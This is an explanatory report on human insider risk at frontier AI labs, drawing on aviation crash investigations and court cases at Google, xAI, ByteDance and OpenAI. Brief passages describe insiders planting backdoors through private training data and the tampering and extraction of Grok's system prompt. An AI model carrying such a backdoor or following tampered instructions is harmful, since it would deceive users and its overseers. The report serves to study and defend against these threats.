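# Can screening and support programs manage insider risk at frontier AI labs?

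## Insiders at AI labs and why airlines are the comparison

An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's premises, systems or information, such as an employee or contractor. Insider risk is the chance that such a person causes harm, weighted by the size of the harm. Banks, armies and nuclear plants have faced this risk for generations, and it now matters a good deal to frontier AI labs, the handful of companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab can't shut out its staff as it would strangers, but it can screen them and help them when they are in difficulty. It is unclear whether either measure does much good, and most of the relevant experience comes from outside the AI industry.

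Security bodies disagree about who counts as an insider. Until May 2023, NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, defined insiders as people who exploit their legitimate access or intend to. It then widened the definition to anyone who has, or once had, authorized access or knowledge, and adopted a separate term, "insider threat", to cover ill intent. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) stays closer to the old sense, defining an insider as someone who betrays trust. The wide definition suits a discussion of screening better because screening applies to everyone with access, and nearly all of them will never harm anyone.

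Insider risk depends on how much harm an act would do as well as how likely it is. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), who draw on Carnegie Mellon University's collection of more than 3,000 insider cases, define it the same way. Under this definition, a very rare act can be a greater risk than everyday pilfering if it does enough harm. Airlines face this kind of risk, and AI labs may too.

### What an AI lab has to protect

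The obvious target for a thief is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, explains that a thief would want them above all else because they are the product of all the expensive work that came before. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture, the layout of the network, from the weights.

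According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a stolen model might also run without any of the developer's safeguards, in the hands of people with no customers or reputation to worry about. The report records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. However, RAND had already counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, so the absence of recorded thefts depends partly on not counting leaks as thefts.

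Research know-how, which includes training code, research plans and the methods that make one lab's models better than another's, is harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, each year. Someone who steals a method rather than a single model can improve every model they train afterwards, provided they have the computers, data and engineers to use it. A lab can watch for the transfer of a frontier model's weights because they run to terabytes, but a valuable method may fit into a few sentences that an employee can memorize.

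Insiders could sabotage a lab's models as well as steal them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, start from the old division of information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, which for a lab means keeping its models secret, untampered with and running. An insider could make a model worse by damaging training runs or data, but ordinary performance tests would probably reveal this. They would be much less likely to reveal a backdoor, a hidden behavior that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. Outsiders can try to plant a backdoor by putting bad data on the public web, but they cannot control whether the lab collects it. The data for the later stages of training come mostly from private sources, and tampering with them generally requires inside access.

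Insiders could also target safeguards, live products and the lab's own use of its models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats misuse of internal models, for example in a large cyberattack, as a separate danger from theft and sabotage. A capable model lets one malicious employee do more harm without stealing anything.

Many of the outer defenses against all of this fail against insiders, because firewalls, passwords and guarded doors only keep out people who lack permission. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on hidden triggers in AI models, notes that insiders begin with valid credentials and know the systems, while outside attackers must first get past the perimeter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put insiders on the third step of a five-step scale of attackers, alongside criminal groups that can field about ten experienced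 professionals for several months on a budget of up to $1 million. The insider has far less money and skill than such a group, but access makes up for this in the sense that a robust defense against either costs about the same.

Access also tends to grow. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which people change jobs inside an organization and keep their old access rights. One remedy is to give fewer people access, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites RAND's weight-security study for making that a priority. Some people will still hold jobs that let them copy model weights, alter training or disable safeguards. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes grading checks by the sensitivity of the job. Most staff would get only basic screening, people who query unreleased models or run tests of dangerous capabilities would get a deeper review, and the few who could move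 raw weights or switch off safeguards would get the closest scrutiny.

Seniority is a poor guide to who those few are. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as legitimate business, and about junior engineers, who handle the training data and weights directly and attract less notice.

### Six kinds of insider

Known cases differ in several ways. Two of the variables Martin and Mercer list are especially useful for choosing remedies: whether the person meant harm before joining, and whether someone outside is directing them.

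A planted agent joins the lab already intending to do harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a capable adversary can train its own people to be strong candidates for sensitive jobs, a method they consider expensive but highly effective. A state that does this can also fabricate the candidates' papers. *AI Security Priorities* gives the example of North Korean operatives and deceptive remote hiring, and warns that conventional background and identity checks may not stop state-backed infiltrators.

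A recruited or coerced employee is honest when hired and changes under outside pressure. Recruiters use money, favors, seduction, and threats. A recruiter may begin by asking for something small and slightly improper, then reveal that it was a serious offense and threaten to report it. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of roughly 1,100 malicious insiders, or 14.0 percent. These people matter out of proportion to their number, since Martin and Mercer rate insiders directed by a hostile state or organized crime group as having the greatest potential for harm.

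Others steal for gain on their own initiative. They may take an employer's secrets to a competitor, sell them, or use them to start a company. Their conduct can look like ordinary ambition until the files turn up elsewhere.

The aggrieved employee wants to hurt the employer, perhaps after a dismissal or a lost promotion. The Carnegie Mellon count found signs of disgruntlement in only 51 people (4.6 percent), although the aggrieved employee is the popular picture of an insider. That figure is probably too low. Gardner and colleagues explain that the university's collection includes only cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of civil or criminal liability, and court papers don't have to describe how the defendant felt about the employer.

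An employee acting on conviction believes the harmful act is right. At an AI lab, that might be someone who thinks powerful models should belong to everybody, or someone who thinks nobody should build them. Such a person may be healthy, well paid and on good terms with colleagues. Someone who lawfully reports a safety concern to a regulator does not belong in this group, though a nervous employer may be tempted to include them.

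The last kind of insider is a person in a mental crisis whose despair or loss of judgment leads them to harm others. Airline regulators took up this problem after a co-pilot deliberately crashed Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015. Most people who go through such a crisis harm nobody, so any measure aimed at the few who do mainly affects people who would not. This is the one kind of insider that writers on AI security have largely left out. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, give three motives for insiders (foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance) and do not include illness. Airline rules grew out of this kind of case, which is a reason to be cautious about applying their lessons to AI labs.

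Insiders do not all have the same motive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention two Americans who spied for foreign states: Ana Montes, whose recruiters appealed to her political views, and Robert Hanssen, who wanted money. A check for debts might have helped identify Hanssen but not Montes.

Carelessness is a different problem from deliberate harm. NPSA and Gardner and colleagues both count unintentional harm as insider risk, which makes sense for a general security program. But a psychological interview does little to prevent a misconfigured server, and the usual remedies are training and better-designed systems. Leaving carelessness aside does omit part of a serious threat. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human routes as the most pressing threat to research know-how, and they included staff who let things slip in conversation as well as staff who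 sell them.

### The stages of personnel security

Personnel security deals with people rather than locks or software. Martin and Mercer divide it into measures taken before an organization trusts someone, measures taken while it trusts them, and the foundations that support both. Their article is mainly about AI systems that misbehave, but the scheme comes from how organizations handle human staff.

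Vetting happens mainly in the first stage. The employer verifies a candidate's identity, criminal record, education and work history, and may also check finances and contacts with hostile groups. Psychological assessment usually happens at this stage too. It consists of tests and interviews of ability, personality and social skills, and under European airline rules it is not a psychiatric diagnosis. An employer can repeat the vetting or the assessment when someone moves into a sensitive post.

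The second stage begins once a person has access. Continuous vetting automatically rechecks records, so that a new arrest or a sudden debt comes to light before the next review. Software can flag unusual behavior on the network, and confidential channels let colleagues report someone who worries them. Martin and Mercer also mention "aftercare", which is the term that best fits a peer support program, a confidential service in which trained colleagues listen to staff in difficulty and refer them to professionals. A reliability program, common in nuclear work, spans both stages because it allows people to do dangerous work only while supervisors and doctors certify them as fit.

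Support and surveillance can conflict. A reporting channel passes concerns to the security office, while a peer supporter normally keeps them private. Staff who suspect that peer supporters pass information to security may not talk to either. Some security services still recommend both. In *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, the country's intelligence service (NZSIS) advises every organization to have a program that spots potential threats early and supports staff who may be vulnerable.

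How much staff believe such promises depends on the foundations, which include governance and culture. These cover who sees assessment results, who decides what happens next, and whether people who ask for help keep their jobs.

The strongest argument for the second stage is timing. Martin and Mercer state that most known insiders turned after joining, and a check at hiring cannot find an intention that does not yet exist. However, known cases may undercount planted agents, because the most skilled ones are the least likely to be discovered. Martin and Mercer accept that the best insiders may never come to light. Even if most insiders do turn after joining, that does not mean anyone can detect the change. Martin and Mercer concede that practitioners still struggle to find valid warning signs, and that much of personnel security rests on custom and limited evidence.

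### Why aviation, and what counts as evidence

Aviation is a useful comparison for three reasons. A few trusted people can do enormous harm quickly. One insider's act led to binding rules that require European airlines to assess pilots psychologically and give them access to peer support. Reviewers have since examined how those rules work, which has not happened with most corporate security programs. The comparison is limited because a pilot who crashes an aircraft is not hiding a theft, as an insider at an AI lab might be, and because regulators already license pilots and doctors already examine them.

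The evidence on such measures comes in several forms, and they do not agree. Accident investigations and court records can establish that a particular route to harm exists and what colleagues or doctors knew beforehand. They do not show how many other people had the same signs and did no harm, because nobody investigates those people. Arithmetic can partly make up for this by estimating how many harmless people a test would flag for each dangerous one, given assumptions about how rare offenders are and how accurate the test is. Investigators who start from a single disaster tend to find warnings that look obvious in hindsight, but the same warnings can be nearly useless for screening a whole workforce.

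Studies of test validity measure how closely a score tracks later misconduct, but usually only misconduct that is common enough to count, and sabotage is too rare. Program evaluations can show whether an employer put a measure in place and whether staff used it, but seldom whether it prevented a catastrophe, since a few years without one would be expected anyway. Anonymous surveys are the best source on what people conceal from employers and doctors, though those who choose to answer may not be representative. Administrative records from nuclear, biological and secret work show how many people a program removed and why, but not what those people would have done had they stayed. Only experiments, in which researchers change how an organization treats one group and leave another alone, can isolate cause and effect, and for practical and ethical reasons they cover far smaller offenses than stealing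 a model or crashing a plane.

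## Accident investigations of pilots who crashed on purpose

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The main source on how he came to be at the controls is *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator. The investigators had his medical file, but his relatives and private doctors used their right to refuse interviews, so the findings about his motives are largely inference.

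### Germanwings Flight 9525

The co-pilot had passed a demanding selection process. In 2008 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants for pilot training, after tests of reasoning and personality and interviews that could include psychologists. That April, aged 20, he obtained the medical certificate that every airline pilot needs, with no restrictions. His severe depression began in August, so a psychological test would have had to predict it about four months ahead to screen him out.

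He broke off his training that November. He had suicidal thoughts, made several pacts with his psychiatrist not to kill himself, and took antidepressants from January to July 2009. When he applied to renew his certificate in April 2009, he declared a hospital stay, and Lufthansa's aeromedical center withheld the certificate. The center refused him again on 14 July, then issued a certificate two weeks later. His psychiatrist had described him as "entirely healthy", and a second psychiatrist, working for the center, had agreed based on reports from the clinicians treating him. The new certificate would become invalid if the depression returned.

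This was probably the best chance to monitor him more closely. The condition did not require him to see a psychiatrist regularly or have more frequent check-ups than other pilots. European rules that Germany had not yet adopted would have required the center to refer the decision to the national regulator. The BEA accepts that a referral might not have changed the outcome, but regards it as an opportunity for a different decision. The American regulator, which also knew about the depression, refused him a lower grade of certificate in July 2010, then granted it 20 days later after reading letters from his psychiatrist and psychotherapist. An independent examination, or regular psychiatric follow-up as a condition of flying, would have been a stronger check than rereading the same documents.

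Even follow-up might have missed his relapse. The examiners who saw him each year until July 2014 knew his history and judged his state of mind by talking to him and observing him. None of them saw signs of a relapse, and there may have been none, since his new symptoms appeared about five months after the last examination. A psychiatrist might well have found him healthy that July. With checks every six months, he would have been examined again in January 2015, when he was already ill, but detecting the illness would still have depended on him answering honestly.

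From December 2014 he complained of poor eyesight and sleeplessness, and several eye specialists found no physical cause. In February a physician diagnosed an anxiety disorder and a psychosomatic disorder and referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist. His psychiatrist prescribed antidepressants. On 10 March the physician suspected psychosis and referred him for hospital treatment. Two days later the physician signed him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash. Most of the experts the BEA consulted thought the records fitted a psychotic depressive episode, though they could not exclude other disorders.

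At least two doctors knew the Germanwings co-pilot was seriously unwell, and they probably knew he was a pilot. None of his doctors told the airline or the regulator. Under German law, doctors who broke confidentiality faced up to a year in prison. The law made an exception for averting imminent danger but did not define the term. The BEA suggests that the doctors also assumed he would stay at home, since they had given him sick notes. He withheld three of those notes from Germanwings, including one for 19 days.

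A clear duty for doctors to report patients who endanger the public, as in Canada, Israel and Norway, might have grounded the Germanwings pilot. But a pilot who expects a doctor to report him may stop seeing doctors. A smaller change could also have worked. If his doctor had sent the sick note straight to the airline, with no diagnosis on it, Germanwings would have known not to roster him, and he would have kept his medical privacy.

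His colleagues had less information. In three months he had six recorded periods of sickness and flew on 35 days, but the airline knew about only some of the sickness because he had withheld some of his sick notes. Nobody who flew with him reported a concern. Airline pilots may fly together only a few times, which makes gradual changes hard to notice. Colleagues respond better when the illness is obvious. In 2012 a JetBlue captain began to ramble about religion in flight, and his first officer brought an off-duty captain into the cockpit and diverted the plane while passengers restrained the sick captain.

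Only the co-pilot knew all the facts, and the rules required him to stop flying and consult an aviation doctor, but he had a lot to lose by doing so. His share of the training costs was €60,000, and he had borrowed about €41,000 to pay it. If he had permanently lost his license, the company's insurance would have made a single payment of €58,799, with nothing for lost future salary. In December 2014 he wrote that the condition on his certificate was making it hard to buy more cover. Disclosing his first depression had therefore left him with more to lose financially if he disclosed a second. The BEA contrasts his situation with that of staff at EDF, the French nuclear operator, which moves employees who become medically unfit to other posts on the same pay. Such a guarantee might have helped in December, but by March he may have been too ill to consider it.

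Germanwings staff could also get peer support from the Mayday Foundation, which began work in 1994 and was helping 300 to 400 pilots at German airlines each year. The BEA found no record that the co-pilot used it, and could not establish why he had not. The program could have prevented the crash only if he or someone close to him had called and a volunteer had then persuaded him to stop flying.

One more warning sign appeared on the morning of the crash, during the outbound flight to Barcelona. While the captain was out of the cockpit for four and a half minutes, the co-pilot repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest available, and restored a normal one just before the captain came back. The plane was already descending on a controller's instructions, and its path did not change. Investigators think this may have been a rehearsal. The aircraft was transmitting the selected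 altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it, and the airline used its own copy of the flight data only for later analysis. To prevent the crash, someone would have had to see the setting live, recognize the danger and act within about two hours. This is the closest thing in the case to the odd network behavior that a lab's monitoring software might flag.

On the return flight the captain left again, and within 30 seconds of the door closing the co-pilot had set the altitude to 100 feet. The descent took ten minutes. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, assuming that any attacker would be outside the cockpit. A flight attendant in the cockpit might have opened the door or broken the co-pilot's focus on dying. Within three days of the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended keeping two people in the cockpit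 at all times. The BEA regards this as useful but not sufficient. A second person in the cockpit did not prevent two earlier crashes. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia crashed a DC-8 into the sea while his co-pilot pulled against him, and in 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain dived an ATR 42 into the ground with his co-pilot beside him.

### Other deliberate and suspected crashes

The Germanwings co-pilot had a long psychiatric record, but investigators reported none for the relief first officer of EgyptAir Flight 990, which dived into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999 with 217 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *EgyptAir Flight 990, Boeing 767-366ER, SU-GAP, 60 Miles South of Nantucket, Massachusetts* (2002), an aviation medical examination had found the first officer fit three months before the crash, and a close friend knew of no medical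 complaints.

The relief pilot asked to take over 20 minutes after takeoff, although relief crews usually waited three or four hours. When the captain went to the toilet, the relief pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the engines back to idle and pushed the nose down, repeating quietly "I rely on God". The captain hurried back and asked what was happening. The two halves of the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, then moved in opposite directions, as they would if one pilot was pulling and the other pushing. About ten seconds later the captain began telling the relief pilot to pull too. The board tested several mechanical failures in detail and ruled them out.

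The NTSB found that the first officer's control inputs caused the crash, but it did not determine his reason. Egypt's investigators disagreed and, Learmount reports, considered a double failure in the elevator's actuators plausible. If the NTSB is right, closer medical follow-up and a reporting duty for doctors would not have helped, because there was nothing to act on.

LAM Mozambique Flight 470 resembles Germanwings more closely. The plane crashed in Namibia on 29 November 2013, killing 33 people. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2014) from Namibia's Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations describes the events using the flight recorders. After the first officer left for the toilet, the captain lowered the target altitude in three steps from 38,000 feet to 592 feet, which was below ground level there. He then extended the speed brakes while someone banged on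 the door. The captain's medical certificate was valid and had no restrictions.

*Human tragedy of the LAM Mozambique air crash* (Moores, 2016) summarizes Namibia's final report, which attributed the crash to the captain's actions and found that they were probably deliberate. He had separated from his wife, his son had died a year earlier in a suspected suicide, and his daughter had recently had heart surgery. Investigators could not obtain his financial records. LAM already required two people in the cockpit at all times, a rule that Europe would recommend 16 months after the crash. But the recorder picked up no conversation after the first officer left, which suggests that nobody took his place.

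Air Botswana's crash on 11 October 1999 is the closest to a work grievance on the BEA's list of earlier events. A pilot who had lost his license on medical grounds took an ATR 42 and deliberately crashed it at Gaborone airport, killing only himself. The entry gives no motive, so anger at the airline is a guess. The medical system had done its job by finding him unfit to fly, but the next step failed because he could still get into an aircraft. An AI lab faces the same problem if it moves someone out of a sensitive post but leaves their passwords working.

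China Eastern Flight 5735, which crashed on 21 March 2022 and killed 132 people, is harder to classify because China has announced no official cause. Bloomberg (2026) reported in May that the Chinese authorities had still not released a final report, citing national security. Hall (2026) reported for Reuters that the regulator had last issued an update in March 2024, although international guidelines call for one on every anniversary.

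According to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, the American safety board released a 33-page document on the flight's recorders on 29 April 2026, in reply to a freedom-of-information request. Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash* reports that the data indicate someone cut off the fuel to both engines by hand and that the plane was then forced into a steep dive. China's regulator had earlier complained that speculation about the crash had "gravely misled the public", Hall reports. The recorder data point to a deliberate act, but no investigating authority has formally concluded that the crash was deliberate or named anyone as responsible.

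### How often pilots do this

The BEA searched its own database and that of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, for events in public air transport since 1980, excluding terrorism. It found 12 in which a crew member acted deliberately, may have done so, or had a mental disorder that affected the flight. Six were fatal crashes that were, or may have been, deliberate: Japan Airlines in 1982, Royal Air Maroc in 1994, SilkAir in 1997, Air Botswana and EgyptAir in 1999, and LAM in 2013. Including Germanwings, there were seven such crashes in about 35 years, or one every five years, and they killed 573 people.

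The count may be too high, because Egypt disputes the finding on Flight 990 and investigators in the SilkAir case only failed to find a technical explanation. It may also be too low, because states and airlines are reluctant to report such events and some legal proceedings kept medical details from investigators.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose in round numbers that the world's airlines averaged 20 million flights a year over those 35 years and employed 200,000 pilots. Seven crashes would then come to one in 100 million flights, or one pilot in a million each year. At that rate, the chance that a given pilot would crash on purpose during a 30-year career is about one in 33,000. Doubling or halving the assumptions leaves the act extremely rare.

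Medical rules for pilots had focused on incapacitation rather than deliberate crashes. Some European regulators apply a "1 percent rule", under which a pilot with a medical condition may fly if it has at most a 1 percent chance of incapacitating them in the coming year. The rule assumes that a second pilot can take over, and ICAO's calculation assumes that this fails in at most 1 in 100 cases. A pilot who wants to crash can defeat this safeguard by waiting until the other pilot leaves the cockpit. The BEA therefore suggested a limit at least 100 times stricter, 0.01 percent, for the risk of missing a mental disorder that could lead to a deliberate crash.

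On the rough figures above, the average pilot's yearly risk is already 100 times lower than the 0.01 percent limit. The limit could therefore matter only for a small group whose risk is far above average, such as pilots with a history of severe illness. The BEA recommends psychiatric follow-up for pilots with such a history, but it concedes that nobody has shown closer checks would bring even their risk down to 0.01 percent.

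The rate may also vary over time. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* (Vuorio, Laukkala and colleagues, 2018) found a rise in suicides by private pilots in the United States in the year after the attacks of September 2001. An average over 35 years could hide short periods of higher risk after a widely reported event.

### Hindsight and the missing comparison

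The Germanwings investigation established that a pilot could lock himself in the cockpit and be alone at the controls for ten minutes, that a pilot could withhold sick notes from his airline, and that doctors had legal reasons not to disclose a patient's condition. An airline could fix each of these weaknesses without knowing which pilot, if any, would exploit it next.

Personal warning signs are harder to interpret. After the LAM crash, The Herald quoted a colleague who said the captain had been "very depressed" for two months over his marriage. Yet according to Moores's summary, the final report describes a cordial cockpit conversation before the first officer left. A summary of the investigation, *E190, en route, Bwabwata National Park Namibia, 2013*, says investigators could not establish a motive for suicide. Divorce, bereavement and a sick child look like warnings in hindsight, but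 they are common in any large workforce.

Minor details also seem more significant after a crash. On the EgyptAir recording, the first officer complains that the relief pilot, who had displaced him, does as he pleases. Without the crash, this would be ordinary grumbling. The relief pilot had also never become a captain, and colleagues told the NTSB that he preferred the privileges of being a senior first officer. Without their account, his rank might suggest a grievance.

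The Germanwings co-pilot had six spells of sickness in three months. Their value as a warning depends on how many of the airline's roughly 780 pilots had similar sickness records that winter. Depression is common, and so is concealing it. About a tenth of people report having had depression at some point. Between 1992 and 1997, some 1,200 pilots with diagnosed depression phoned an American medical advisory service, and about three quarters said they would keep flying, either untreated or on medication they would hide from the regulator.

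Australia has let some pilots fly on antidepressants since 1987, and the BEA cites a study that matched 481 holders of aviation medical certificates who were prescribed the drugs with a similar group who were not. Over about ten years, the group prescribed antidepressants had 18 accidents and 113 lesser incidents, compared with 15 accidents and 131 lesser incidents in the other group. None of the differences was statistically significant. The study covered people the authorities knew about, so it offers little guidance on hidden psychosis, and it was far too small to detect an act as rare as a deliberate crash. Still, it is evidence against treating an antidepressant prescription as a sign of danger.

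The same gap in the evidence can make support programs look worse than they are. The Germanwings investigators found that the co-pilot had apparently never called the Mayday Foundation, but they had no way to count the pilots who did call, stopped flying for a while and never crashed.

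## Court records and company statements on insiders at AI companies

The public record of thefts from AI companies comes from prosecutors trying to prove a charge, employers suing former staff, and company statements a few sentences long. These sources are precise about files, logs and dates but much less informative about motive. No independent body reconstructs the event, obtains medical records and publishes its findings, as the BEA does after a plane crash.

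### Trade secrets at Google and xAI

The fullest record concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He worked on the computing systems that train and run AI models, so he had authorized access to the documents he took. According to the March 2024 indictment, he began copying them in May 2022. He pasted material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid an immediate alert. Fortune (2024) reported after his arrest that he had been secretly working with two China-based companies. He founded one of them, Zhisuan, in 2023. Business Today (2026) says Zhisuan proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors cited plans to copy Google's computing platform and upgrade it for Chinese needs.

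Google took about 19 months to discover the main theft. In December 2023 it noticed Ding uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month. Google searched his older network activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Camera footage then showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was abroad.

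A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 after an 11-day trial. SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) reports that he stole more than 2,000 pages and lists seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government). Business Today reports that only the theft convictions stood, because the judge found that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

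On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. He also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). A sentence this short probably does little to deter someone who hopes to build a company on what they take.

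In February 2026 federal prosecutors charged three engineers in California over Google secrets that allegedly went to Iran. Two are sisters who had worked at Google, and the third is one sister's husband, who worked at another technology company. The secrets concern the security of phone processors, so the case involves an AI company but not its AI models. Google's security systems flagged one sister's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then signed a statement that she had not shared its confidential information with outsiders. Prosecutors allege that in December 2023, the night before the couple flew to Iran, she took about two dozen photographs of her husband's work screen. Software that monitors file transfers would not detect photographs taken with a phone.

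In both Google cases, the employee signed a reassuring statement after monitoring raised an alarm. A thief would sign the same statement as an honest employee, so it is useful mainly as evidence in a later prosecution. The Germanwings medical checks had a similar weakness.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found an alleged theft much faster. It sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he copied confidential files on its Grok models from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned. He had helped to develop the models, so this was again material he could see as part of his job. According to the complaint, he had sold nearly $7 million of company stock and accepted a job at OpenAI, and he renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying. A routine review of security logs revealed it on 11 August, 17 days afterward. xAI says he admitted taking files,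 and in September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred him from using or sharing them. These remain one side's allegations in a civil suit.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for it at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI amended its complaint, and in June Lin dismissed it again, this time with no further chance to amend. As Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports, she held that asking new hires about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal trade secrets. Her reasoning matters for anyone designing a warning system, since resigning to join a rival is a common and lawful event that also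 happens to precede many thefts.

### Interference with models at ByteDance and xAI

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has made the clearest public allegation of sabotage. In October 2024 it said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It denied online claims that he had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unaffected. In November it sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to the company, he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team divided computing resources.

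An intern could apparently access the code for his colleagues' training runs, which supports Banerjee and Aarne's concern about junior staff. The alleged sabotage was easier to notice than a backdoor would have been, because it wasted computing power and spoiled experiments.

The two incidents at xAI involved Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot. In February 2025 users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer attributed the line to an employee who had added it without approval, thinking it would help. In May Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change that had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent staff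 from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI named nobody publicly in its statement on the May incident and gave no motive. Members of the public noticed both changes because the results appeared in public. The remedies it chose in May did not require knowing anything about the person responsible. A second reviewer would stop a malicious employee, a careless one, or one who guesses wrongly at what the boss wants.

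### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using a device to intercept, or try to intercept, conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The charge is unproven, but if it is true, he used his ordinary building access to record, or try to record, discussions that his job gave him no right to hear.

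ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when the recorder was placed, and that OpenAI then added one, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. In another room, he also left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recording device. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

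In hindsight, some of the alleged preparation looks like a warning sign. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes court documents alleging that about six weeks earlier, the engineer asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. Office cameras placed him near the room on ten days in September. But employees often look for meeting rooms, so the questions meant little on their own. The requests for help building an encrypted recorder were a much stronger warning sign, but they came from a chatbot account linked to his wife, which an employer would normally have no legitimate reason to check.

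His motive is in dispute. Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Prosecutors also point to his one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyers answer that he bought the family's tickets for paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that he was weeks away from a US citizenship interview.

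Judge Alex Tse first kept him in jail, then allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete. The next day they asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) dates the hearing to 3 December.

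Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors now say investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. If they are right, OpenAI's defenses were weaker than its discovery of one recorder within two days suggests, because the other recordings had gone unnoticed.

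### The dismissed safety researchers

News that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers broke on 1 October 2026, the day after staff found the recorder. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI says the three violated its rules for handling sensitive information. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged recipient was an outside AI safety organization. The case should therefore not be counted as another theft.

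OpenAI has a reasonable case for enforcing such rules. A lab cannot protect its research if each employee decides privately who may see it. A well-meaning recipient may have poor security or pass the material on. An exception for good motives would also be easy to abuse, because a thief could claim to have them.

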